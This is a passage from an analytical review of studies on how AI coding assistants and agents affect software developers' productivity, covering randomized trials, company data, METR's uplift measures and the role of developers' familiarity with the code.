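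The interval is wide because each engineer did one task once. Times ranged from under five minutes to four and a half hours, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2025 trial had far fewer people but timed each one on many tasks, with and without AI, so consistent differences between developers mattered less. Paradis and colleagues also acknowledge that they were evaluating their own company's tools, which outsiders can't use, and that a task designed to take under three hours may not represent larger projects.

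*Dear Diary* (2024) cites a similar experiment at ANZ Bank, in which programmers given Copilot for a set of tasks were 42% more productive on average.

The reported percentages become easier to compare as speeds. The table assumes that pull requests stayed the same size in the company trials.

| Trial | Work measured | Speed with AI, without AI = 1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | One small new program | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
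| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | One task in unfamiliar company code | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | Ordinary work, counted in pull requests | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Developers' own tasks in familiar code | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |

Google's "21% faster" and the companies' "26% more" are almost the same speed. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the Google trial timed a single coding task, while the company trials counted what people produced in a week that also included meetings and reviewing other people's work. If coding filled only part of the week, producing 26% more would require a much larger speedup in coding, unless people also moved hours from other work into coding.

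The intervals for the company trials and the 2025 trial do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for their opposite results, but the gap is narrow. Including the abandoned Accenture trial lowers the bottom of the company interval to 1.02, and the strictest interval for the 2025 trial reaches just above 1. The freelancers gained much more with an early version of the same Copilot, so the kind of task and the kind of programmer might change the result a lot.

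### Ant Group's field experiment

The Chinese technology company Ant Group introduced its own coding model, CodeFuse, in September 2023. Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, compared 335 programmers who received it with 884 who didn't, and concluded that it increased the lines of code programmers wrote by 55%. One of the four authors works at Ant Group.

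The researchers call this a field experiment, but it was not a randomized trial in the sense used here. The 335 programmers in the treatment group all belonged to two departments, and the control group worked in others. The researchers matched each programmer with others of similar seniority, experience and earlier output, but a deadline or product launch in either department during the experiment would still look like an effect of CodeFuse.

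Before CodeFuse was introduced, the two groups wrote almost the same amount of code. Afterwards one group's output rose by about 33% and the other's fell by 20%. The authors attribute the fall to China's October holiday. They report the rise in the control group, which contradicts their conclusion and is presumably a mistake. If the CodeFuse group's output was the one that rose, it did so during the same holiday that supposedly reduced the other group's. That could mean that AI had a very large effect, or that the departments were on different schedules.

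The size of the gain is uncertain as well. The researchers treat a difference between logarithms as a percentage, which is accurate only for small changes. A difference of 0.55 is an increase of 73%. Code that programmers accepted directly from CodeFuse accounts for 11 to 18 points of the reported gain. The researchers infer that the rest came from time saved elsewhere, but they did not measure it. Lines of code are also easy to inflate, so this study offers the weakest evidence of the four for a lab that wants to know how much work AI gets done.

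### A mixed literature

Reviews of the wider research give a less favourable picture than the best-known results. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviews 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants published since 2023. Together they used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, with about six in a typical paper. Measures with the same name often weren't comparable. For example, some researchers timed tasks, while others asked developers to rate how much time they had saved.

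The reviewers could classify the direction of 167 results from the 27 papers that set out to study productivity. Of these results, 63% were positive, 10% negative, 23% neutral and the rest mixed. These shares depended heavily on the kind of evidence.

| Kind of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors describe a tendency without testing it | 82% | 6% | 13% |
| Authors test it statistically | 54% | 32% | 13% |
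| Based on developers' perceptions | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Based on objective measurement | 55% | 30% | 14% |

Counting results by direction gives a tiny gain the same weight as a doubling of speed, and it records a trial as neutral when the trial was too small to detect an effect, as Accenture's was for pull requests. Several results often come from one paper, which is why Wittig and colleagues call their statistical comparisons exploratory. The pattern matters for frontier labs because much of the evidence from inside them consists of staff perceptions, the kind of result that is most often positive.

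The review also found little information about the conditions under which AI helps. Only 15 of the 27 papers discussed outside factors that might explain their results. Of the 44 factors the reviewers listed, 21 came only from the 2025 trial.

### Company data on coding agents

None of the company and fixed-task trials from 2022 to 2024 gave programmers a coding agent. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) argues that economists had previously studied only completion and chat tools. It counts the 2025 trial among those studies, which isn't quite right, because developers in that trial used Cursor's agent on more than half the tasks that allowed AI.

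Companies have since measured agents on a large scale, mostly without randomizing. Murphy-Hill et al. (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company introduced two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Adopters merged roughly 24% more pull requests. Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, which spread mainly through their social networks, so the reliability of the comparison depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between adopters and other engineers.

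Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a larger increase. Cursor, which sells the tool he studied, reports his finding that companies merged 39% more pull requests after its agent became the default. According to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, the study compared 24 organizations using Cursor with eight similar ones that weren't, and found no significant short-term rise in code that developers later had to undo. Eight companies is a small control group, and a company that adopts an agent early may be changing other things at the same time.

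Neither figure is much higher than the 26% from Copilot's autocomplete, although agents can do far more. This doesn't show that agents add little, because the control groups differ. In 2026 an engineer who declines an agent probably still has autocomplete and chat, while control developers in 2022 mostly had no generative AI, so the newer studies measure a gain on top of the older one. The Copilot trials also showed that comparing users with non-users can give estimates far above or far below a randomized one.

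*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* compared weaker and stronger AI at a large IT services firm based in India in July and August 2026. Its registry entry describes a one-day experiment in which employees work through fourteen programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours. The experiment randomly assigns each person to work without AI, with Copilot restricted to Claude Haiku (the smallest of Anthropic's models on offer), or with Copilot and a choice of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The tasks add features to an internal application whose code has never been online, so the models can't have seen it in training, and hidden tests grade the work. The results would separate the gain from having any AI from the gain from having a better model, which the Copilot trials could not do. A single day of set tasks would still differ greatly from a week of work in a research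 lab.

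## Time saved, output counted and value added

Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomizing it, so AI could affect the result only by changing how long the work took. Cui and colleagues counted developers' output over ordinary working weeks, and that count can also rise if developers split their work into smaller pieces or take on extra small tasks.

Measuring output in lines of code could have reversed the 2025 result. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour and took 19% longer, so they wrote about 24% more lines per hour worked. The 47% could be due to chance, but Kwa gives a firmer estimate for the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Counting pull requests would probably still have shown a slowdown, because developers submitted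 one when a task was ready, and having AI for one task didn't add others to the list.

Developers in the company trials could take on more work, so the 26% increase in completed tasks may include some that AI made worth doing and others that developers did only because AI made them easy.

### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity. METR distinguishes three measures of it, because people who get AI change what they work on. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster the person does their current work than they would without AI. Uplift in value is how much more valuable AI makes the person's output.

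Cunningham and Whitfill define the two time measures exactly. In the notation of the transfer rule, $x_j$ is the number of tasks of kind $j$ that a person did before AI, and $t_j$ and $t'_j$ are the hours each takes without and with it. Adding $x'_j$ for the number the person does now gives

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{\sum_j x_j t_j}{\sum_j x_j t'_j}, \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{\sum_j x'_j t_j}{\sum_j x'_j t'_j}$$

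Uplift on old tasks is the transfer rule's result expressed as a speed. Uplift in value is $u(x')/u(x)$, where $u$ is what the person is trying to produce, such as profit or research papers.

METR's example is the engineer from the first section, for whom AI cuts the time a pull request takes from an hour to 30 minutes. METR values her day as the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so neither has value without the other. Under this formula, she does best by splitting her eight hours evenly, with or without AI. In a more extreme version, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one.

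| | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8 ÷ 6 hours = +33% | 8 ÷ 4.8 hours = +67% |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 ÷ 4 = +41% | 4 ÷ 1.79 = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 ÷ 8 hours = +50% | 24 ÷ 8 hours = +200% |
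| Rise in the number of pull requests | +100% | +400% |

The number of pull requests rises by more than any of the three measures because it excludes the half of her day that AI didn't speed up. If the same formula held for the company trials, and developers did as much other work as before, 26% more pull requests would raise the value of their output by about 12%.

### Why uplift in value lies in between

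The order of the three measures doesn't depend on the square root. In the milder case, the engineer could use AI to do 1.33 times as much of everything she did before, which would be worth 1.33 times as much. She would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least that, so uplift in value can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

The same reasoning, applied to the day before AI, gives the upper limit. The work she now does in an eight-hour day would have taken her twelve hours by hand, so before AI she could have done two thirds of it in a day, for two thirds of the value. The work she actually chose then must have been worth at least that much. Her new day is therefore worth at most 1.5 times her old one, a ratio equal to the uplift on new tasks.

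This reasoning requires that she divides a fixed number of hours to produce the most value, and that she knows how much AI speeds up each task. It also requires that doing twice as much of every task doubles the total value, which may not hold in research, where a second batch of experiments can add less knowledge than the first. METR adds that people sometimes spend time on a tool now because they expect it to help later, and that any division of a day into tasks is partly arbitrary. METR concludes that the order could reverse in practice.

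Developers in the 2025 trial did not meet the requirement of knowing how AI affected their speed. A developer who knew that AI was slowing them down could have left it switched off, so a well-informed person's uplift on old tasks would never fall below 1. Suppose an engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up her pull requests, when it makes each one take 19% longer, and she moves two of her four hours of document writing to pull requests. Her uplift is 0.91 on old tasks and 0.88 on new tasks. Her uplift in value is 0.79, because she has given up documents to do more of the work that AI slows down.

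### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that a person does only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would take by hand. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by Cunningham (2026) that likens AI to making a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. Drivers who switch get a better car, but they had already decided it wasn't worth the old price difference.

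Cunningham also imagines a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who then spends 1% of their income on gold would have needed about twice the income to buy the same things at the old prices. The machine made them less than twice as well off, though, because they bought almost no gold before and so can't have valued the extra gold at anything like the old price.

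Either Cunningham or Whitfill, who wrote the METR note together, began building apps for his own use when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken him months now takes minutes, but both judge the change in value to be modest because he had built almost no apps before. For tasks like this, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

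A similar problem arises when a researcher multiplies a speedup by the share of time it applies to. Cunningham calculates the gain from a fivefold speedup on work that takes 10% of a person's time. If 10% was the share before AI, output rises by 8.7% when the faster work can't replace any of the person's other work, and by 40% when it substitutes for that work fairly well. If 10% is the share after AI, output rises by 40% in the first case and 8.7% in the second. Without substitution, the faster work takes up less of the day than it used to, so a 10% share now means it once took about 36%. A researcher with a time diary from a lab that already uses agents therefore also needs a diary from before, or some knowledge of what staff would do without them.

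Cadillac tasks still have some value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete second version of a project's statistics, built as a single check. He argues that people who choose to spend an hour on such work must value it at least as much as an hour of their ordinary work. Most of them get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so for them each hour it would have taken by hand is worth at least one twenty-fifth of an ordinary hour. This lower bound is very low, and it assumes that people aren't doing the work for fun.

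### Much more code, a few more releases

The best evidence that output counts rise more than results comes from GitHub. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They estimated the effect of adopting three kinds of tool one after another: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone until they finish.

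| Output | Level after adopting all three, before = 1 |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, which are versions of the software packaged for people to use. With autocomplete alone, the increases were 228% in lines of code, 36% in commits and 10% in releases.

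Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and may have done so just as a busy project began, which would overstate the tools' effect. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. As a check, they also ran the analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps make the estimates more credible, though less so than random assignment would. The shrinking of the gains from lines to releases is probably more reliable than any single figure, because a burst of activity would tend to raise every row of the table.

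They explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human work such as reviewing and planning. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for that human work. If the people at a stage put in the same effort as before, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the stage's output by no more than $(1-\theta)^{-1/3}$, where $\theta$ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises for each 1% more code, starting from pre-AI levels. The limit is 1.26 if $\theta$ is 0.5 and 2.15 if it is 0.9. For simplicity, the model leaves out that developers can move the hours they save on typing into reviewing, which would raise the limit.

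A count of releases doesn't show whether anyone uses the software, so Demirer and colleagues also measured use. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which includes most of what a frontier lab's researchers write.

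### A company that set out to double its count

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

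Pull requests got larger, even though a target like this encourages people to split up their work. The median grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew at least as fast as routine maintenance. He and colleagues conclude that developers weren't gaming the metric, but note that none of their checks measures how much the extra code accomplishes. They can't tell, for instance, whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

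How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and estimated a gain of 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. In their simplest model, the average gain after adoption is 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give estimates of 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

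The number of pull requests also did not reflect changes in code review. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while automated AI review grew from 19% to 84%. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before, which counts against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts are a late and crude measure of quality, and faults that reviewers missed could still appear. The company's spending on Claude Code also rose faster than the number of pull requests, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

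Cui and colleagues assumed that company conventions keep pull requests about the same size. That was plausible for autocomplete, but the median size at this company rose by about three quarters as agents spread, so a pull request from 2026 isn't the same unit of output as one from 2022.

### Figures from labs and their neighbours

Much of the evidence closest to frontier research comes from records of people's work with agents. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each transcript, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output by hand. METR measured the time with AI by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the estimate by the time with AI gave savings of roughly 2 to 12 times, depending on the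 person, or 1.5 to 13 times allowing for uncertainty.

This is uplift only on new tasks for which people used the agent. METR points out that a researcher who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends the other four in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. Some of the work was also optional. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand, wouldn't have existed without AI. If such work were worthless and made up the same share everywhere, a fivefold saving would shrink to about 2.7-fold.

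The language model probably also overestimated how long tasks would take by hand. In most of 34 test cases it gave longer times than people did, and staff's own estimates of their daily speedup were always below the calculated figure. METR calls the result a soft upper bound on the productivity gain.

The person with the largest time saving, a factor of 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 agent sessions at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Developers in the 2025 trial worked on one task at a time, and METR notes that this design may miss gains from running several agents in parallel. Those gains may also overstate the value added, since the third task someone gives an agent may matter less than the first.

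Epoch AI adapted this method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three language models estimated how long 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken by hand, and Epoch added up the middle estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8.2% of those days, more than anyone could do unaided. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, though that was based on only 101 days, and it was 1% or less in each of the next two quarters.

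Epoch doesn't know how long the contributors worked, so it has the numerator of the ratio for new tasks but not the denominator. The three models' estimates also differed, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest on the median pull request, enough to move many days across the 24-hour threshold. The rise over time is harder to dismiss, though longer AI-written code could account for some of it. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built differently.

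Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't reward people for writing more lines, but it says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also describes staff using Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but nobody had thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

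Kwa infers from the eightfold figure that coding agents have probably more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, assuming they split their time between code and other work in the way that produces the most research. His METR colleague Nate Rush also finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If the code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase would be only about 2.5 times.

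### The measure a forecaster needs

| Evidence | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| 2025 trial of experienced developers | Uplift on old tasks |
| Company trials of Copilot | A count of one kind of output |
| Demirer and colleagues | Counts at successive stages, with releases closest to value |
| He and colleagues | A count of one kind of output |
| METR's transcripts | Uplift on new tasks, for agent-assisted work only |
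| Epoch AI's Codex analysis | Estimated hand time for new tasks |
| Anthropic's eightfold rise | A count of lines |

Someone forecasting whether AI will speed up its own development needs to know the uplift in value, meaning research progress, which none of these studies measures. The nearest substitute would be two studies at one lab with the same tools. One would time staff on the kind of work they did before AI, and the other would estimate how long their current work would take without it. If staff choose their tasks sensibly, the uplift in value lies between the two results. At present the lower figure comes from open-source maintainers in early 2025 and the upper one from seven people at METR a year later, so the two figures don't bound the uplift for either group.

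Even a good pair of studies would become less informative as the tools improve. In METR's examples, the gap between the two time measures grows from 17 percentage points when AI doubles the speed of pull requests to 133 points when it makes them five times as fast. Cunningham suggests narrowing the gap by asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, or by adding an artificial delay to tasks, such as a few minutes of solving puzzles, and seeing which ones they drop, since tasks dropped because of a short delay have little value to add.

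He also points out a problem with repeating the 2025 design. By his account, the developers who wrote those lists mostly weren't using AI yet, so the lists were close to old tasks. People who work with agents every day will list things they plan to do because agents exist, so a trial using their lists will measure something closer to uplift on new tasks.

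## Knowing the code and being good without AI

A trial of AI assistance compares how long a task takes with AI and how long it would have taken the same person alone. The time without AI depends heavily on the person. Someone who has maintained a project for years may go straight to the right file and change three lines, while a newcomer may spend the morning looking for the file. If both take the same time with its help, AI saves the newcomer a lot of time and may slow the maintainer down.

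Let $t$ be the time a task takes by hand, $c$ the time spent prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking the result, and $q$ the chance that the person then discards the result and does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI, and the change in completion time, are

$$t' = c + qt, \qquad \frac{t'}{t} - 1 = \frac{c}{t} - (1 - q)$$

AI saves time only if $t$ is longer than $c/(1-q)$. If prompting and checking take 20 minutes and half the attempts fail, AI breaks even on a task that takes 40 minutes by hand. A newcomer who needs two hours by hand would need 80 minutes with AI, a saving of 33%. A maintainer who needs 30 minutes by hand would need 35 minutes with AI, which is 17% longer. General programming skill has the same effect as knowing the code, because it also shortens $t$.

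Knowing the code also helps people use AI. The maintainer can write a more precise request and see sooner whether the answer is right. If that cuts the 20 minutes she spends prompting and checking to 10, she needs 25 minutes with AI instead of 30 without. Only measurement can therefore show whether familiarity raises or lowers the benefit.

### Evidence from the 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited people close to the maintainer's end of this range. On average, participants had made 1,500 commits to their project and worked on it for 59% of its existence. The researchers advertised for people with at least six months as active maintainers, so nobody in the trial was new to the code.

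Familiarity still varied from task to task. Before the coin flip, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert). They also rated how much documentation and searching the task would require, from 1 (a lot) to 3 (none, because they could work from memory). AI slowed them more on tasks where they rated their experience 4 or 5, and also on tasks they could do from memory.

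To estimate these differences, the team added two terms to its regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta_1 \mathrm{AI}_i + \beta_2 X_i + \beta_3 (\mathrm{AI}_i \times X_i) + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$X_i$ is one for a familiar task and zero for an unfamiliar one. AI changes completion time by a fraction $e^{\beta_1} - 1$ on unfamiliar tasks and $e^{\beta_1 + \beta_3} - 1$ on familiar ones, so a positive $\beta_3$ means that AI saves proportionally less time, or adds proportionally more, on familiar tasks.

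Becker and colleagues call the evidence moderate, which seems fair. They collected the ratings only for the second half of the tasks and set the cut-offs to divide those tasks roughly evenly. The ratings also describe the type of task, while the developers knew the project well in every case, so the comparison is between very familiar and slightly less familiar work. It probably understates the contrast with a codebase that someone has never opened.

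Developers' comments fit the pattern. One had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change, and estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another discovered a testing function in their own project through Cursor. But a developer who maintains a very specialized part of a project told the team "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

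The size of the projects may also have mattered. On average, they were about ten years old and had 710 contributors and 1.1 million lines of code. Developers complained that AI changed unrelated parts of the code, struggled with very large files, and put changes in the wrong place, as a new contributor might. One said they knew what data would reach a certain piece of code, and so knew that a strange-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. This developer found such knowledge very hard to put into a prompt.

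In the formula, size and unwritten knowledge raise $q$, and familiarity lowers $t$. All 16 developers knew their projects well and the projects were large on average, so the data can't separate the effect of size from that of familiarity. Becker and colleagues did not compare large projects with small ones, and the evidence on size comes from interviews and from the contrast with earlier trials that used small programs. This matters for a frontier lab, where people may often change code in large projects they don't know well.

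### A maintainer's nineteen tasks

Domenic Denicola, one of the 16 developers, has looked after jsdom since 2012 and is now its only active maintainer. The project has just over a million lines of code and recreates much of a web browser's engine in JavaScript, largely so that programmers can test web pages automatically. On weekends in March and April 2025, he completed 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed, in about 31 hours.

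One of the nine tasks was to write many tests for known bugs. Denicola had Cursor's agent write them. Although the agent had plenty of existing tests in neighbouring folders to imitate, its tests lacked links to the bug reports, tested things nobody had reported, and contained needless comments. He would have accepted this on a small new project, but he wanted a codebase of a million lines to stay consistent, so he kept checking the output and rewriting his prompt. Eventually the agent produced three or four good tests in a row before going wrong again, and he had to restart it. He had forecast an hour, but the task took 4 hours 20 minutes.

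Web standards, which specify browser behavior in English almost as exact as code, caused a different problem. AI had more trouble translating them into code than Denicola expected, because the models tended to write from older versions learned in training instead of from the current text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, kept adding a numeric constant to one feature because older features have such constants, although the current standard doesn't define one for it.

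Denicola also spent over four hours with AI on a performance problem he had expected to take 30 minutes. Neither overrun shows by itself that AI was slower, since nobody knows how long he would have needed by hand, and his forecasts for tasks without AI were also often wrong. One bug fix took 6 minutes instead of the 20 he had forecast. His account is more useful for showing how he lost time, which was mostly by getting output to meet standards he could have met without thinking. He found some of the repetitive work more fun with AI, but doesn't think it was faster.

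### Junior and recently hired developers at Microsoft

The company experiments covered a wider range of people. Microsoft gave Cui and colleagues each developer's hire date and job level, so they could split that trial's participants into junior and senior staff, and at the median length of service, which was between two and four years. They also split developers by the number of pull requests each had made before the experiment.

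| Groups compared | Share who had tried Copilot by the end | Increase in pull requests from using it | p-value for the difference in gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter and longer service | 81.6% and 72.1% | 39% and 13% | 0.21 |
| Junior and senior | 79.2% and 74.4% | 40% and 7% | 0.13 |
| Fewer and more earlier pull requests | Slightly lower for the first group | 33% and 24% | 0.65 |

The p-value means that if both groups really gained the same amount, a gap at least as large as the one between 39% and 13% would appear about one time in five. The evidence that uptake differs by length of service and job level is stronger, since each difference is more than two standard errors from zero.

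The less experienced group also gained more in every comparison of commits and builds, as with pull requests. This adds less support than independent measures would, because all three measures come from the same people in the same weeks, and a junior developer who has a busy month will score higher on each.

The effects of merely being offered Copilot differ more sharply by length of service. Before the control group gained access, the offer raised pull requests by 15% among newer developers and lowered them by 5% among longer-serving ones, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Cui and colleagues point out that such a gap can reflect differences in uptake as well as in benefit. The 15% is also suspiciously large. If a quarter of the newer developers were using Copilot in those weeks, their pull requests would have had to rise by 60% to produce a 15% average increase, which is a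 lot for an autocomplete assistant.

Newer staff were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. Developers who stopped still count as users, so the 13% may understate the gain for longer-serving developers who kept using it.

Developers with longer service accepted 24.3% of Copilot's suggestions, and those with shorter service accepted 25.4%. If experienced developers did gain less, it is more likely because each accepted suggestion saved them less time, as the formula predicts, than because they found fewer suggestions usable.

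### Seniority, tenure and knowledge of a repository

These results and the 2025 trial can't be combined into one rule that AI helps beginners and hinders experts, because the two studies measured different kinds of experience. Microsoft's records show a person's rank and how long they have worked for the company, but not how well they know the code they are working on. An engineer with ten years at Microsoft may have changed teams last month and inherited a module written mostly by a junior colleague.

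Seniority, tenure and knowledge of the repository can affect $t$ in different ways. Senior people tend to have more general skill, which makes them faster in any codebase, but they may also write less code and so have less to speed up. People with longer tenure know the company's tools and habits, and whom to ask. Knowing a repository makes a person faster only in that repository. The developers in the 2025 trial were highly skilled and also knew their repositories well, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

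The long-serving developers at Microsoft still appear to have gained 13%, though the estimate is uncertain. They may have known their code less well than the open-source maintainers did. They also used autocomplete, where rejecting a suggestion takes a second or two, so $c$ is tiny and even an expert can benefit from suggestions that are right a quarter of the time. A failed attempt by an agent can take up half an hour.

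Many people at frontier labs are highly skilled but have short tenure. A researcher with a decade of experience who joined recently would count as "senior" in one row of the Microsoft table, where the estimated gain is 7%, and as "shorter service" in another, where it is 39%.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

If familiarity reduces the benefit, AI should help most when people work with code they have never seen. Anthropic published a relevant randomized trial in January 2026, although its main purpose was to find out whether AI interferes with learning. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python every week for more than a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

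After a warm-up, each participant had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. The setup was partly like an online tutorial and partly like a test, since everyone knew that a quiz would follow. The AI group had a chat assistant beside their code that could see their work and write a correct solution on request. Nobody could use AI in the quiz.

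The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a saving of 8% that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The groups differed much more on the quiz that tested their understanding, where the AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Anthropic reports that the AI group scored "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower.

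The team watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
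| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The people who handed over the whole task learned little, but they took 22% less time than the control group, close to the 21% that Google's engineers saved in unfamiliar company code. People chose their own way of working and the groups are tiny, so the table can't show that asking conceptual questions causes better learning. The more able participants may have preferred to write the code themselves.

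This is weak support for the idea that AI helps most on unfamiliar code. A trial of 52 people could easily miss a real time saving of 10% or 20%, and the time limit and the upcoming quiz both made a large one less likely. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. An agent that edited the files directly would probably have been faster than a chat window.

Anthropic expects AI to save more time on repetitive or familiar tasks, which seems to contradict what Becker and colleagues found. The two can be reconciled if "familiar" means familiar to the model in one case and to the person in the other. Kinds of tasks that thousands of programmers have done before are familiar to the model, which lowers $q$, while a codebase that one person has maintained for years is familiar only to that person, which lowers $t$. AI should therefore save the most time on common kinds of tasks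 in code the person doesn't know, such as writing a standard web page in a language they have never used.

The learning that the quizzes measure also affects later measurements of speed. Someone who learns a library by hand can do the next task faster alone, so AI can save them less time. Someone who hands the work to AI stays a newcomer and would still be slow alone, so AI keeps saving them a lot of time. Becker and colleagues raise a related worry that people's skills may decline as they use AI, in which case part of a measured speedup would come from the control group working more slowly.

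### Applying this to a lab

Several features of frontier labs suggest small gains from AI assistance. Their engineers are among the most skilled in the industry, so they can do many tasks quickly by hand. Their most important code is private, so a model can't have learned it unless the lab trained the model on it. Much of what makes a change acceptable may be unwritten, such as which training option everyone avoids because it once ruined a run. A person who has worked on the same part of a training system for three years is in much the same position as Denicola with jsdom.

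A model's lack of training on private code is a weaker reason to expect small gains than it looks. Copilot learned from public projects on GitHub, yet it helped developers at Microsoft, Accenture and the manufacturer who were working on proprietary code. The 2025 trial used public projects and found a slowdown. These studies differ in many other ways, but AI can evidently help with code it wasn't trained on, and training on a project doesn't guarantee a gain. Denicola's trouble with web standards shows that training on an old version can even do harm. For a codebase that changes every day, a coding agent's ability to read the files it needs when it starts a task matters more than whether it was trained on them.

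Other features of lab work point to larger gains. Labs' code is often new, and much of it is scripts that a researcher runs for one experiment and never opens again. Agents' work in early 2025 fell short because it lacked documentation and tests, which don't matter in a throwaway script. Nobody reviews these scripts, so $c$ also falls, unless an unnoticed error ruins the experiment.

Researchers also work outside their specialties. Someone who designs training methods may need a web page for reading model outputs, or a change to a scheduling system that another team wrote. Such work takes them a long time by hand, so AI can save a huge amount of time, but these are often Cadillac tasks, which they would not have done without AI.

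A lab can also write down some of what its staff know so that a model can use it, though this won't capture conventions that people follow without noticing. Denicola did not write a file of rules telling the agent how jsdom's tests should look, because he judged that it wasn't worth the effort for nine tasks over a few weekends. At a company with hundreds of engineers in the same codebase, such a file would within days save more time than it took to write, and the company could also connect its agents to design documents and old discussions.

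These arguments lead to opposite conclusions partly because they apply to different people at the same lab. The maintainers of a lab's core training code probably resemble the developers in the 2025 trial, but the researchers who use that code to run experiments probably don't.

### vLLM and SGLang

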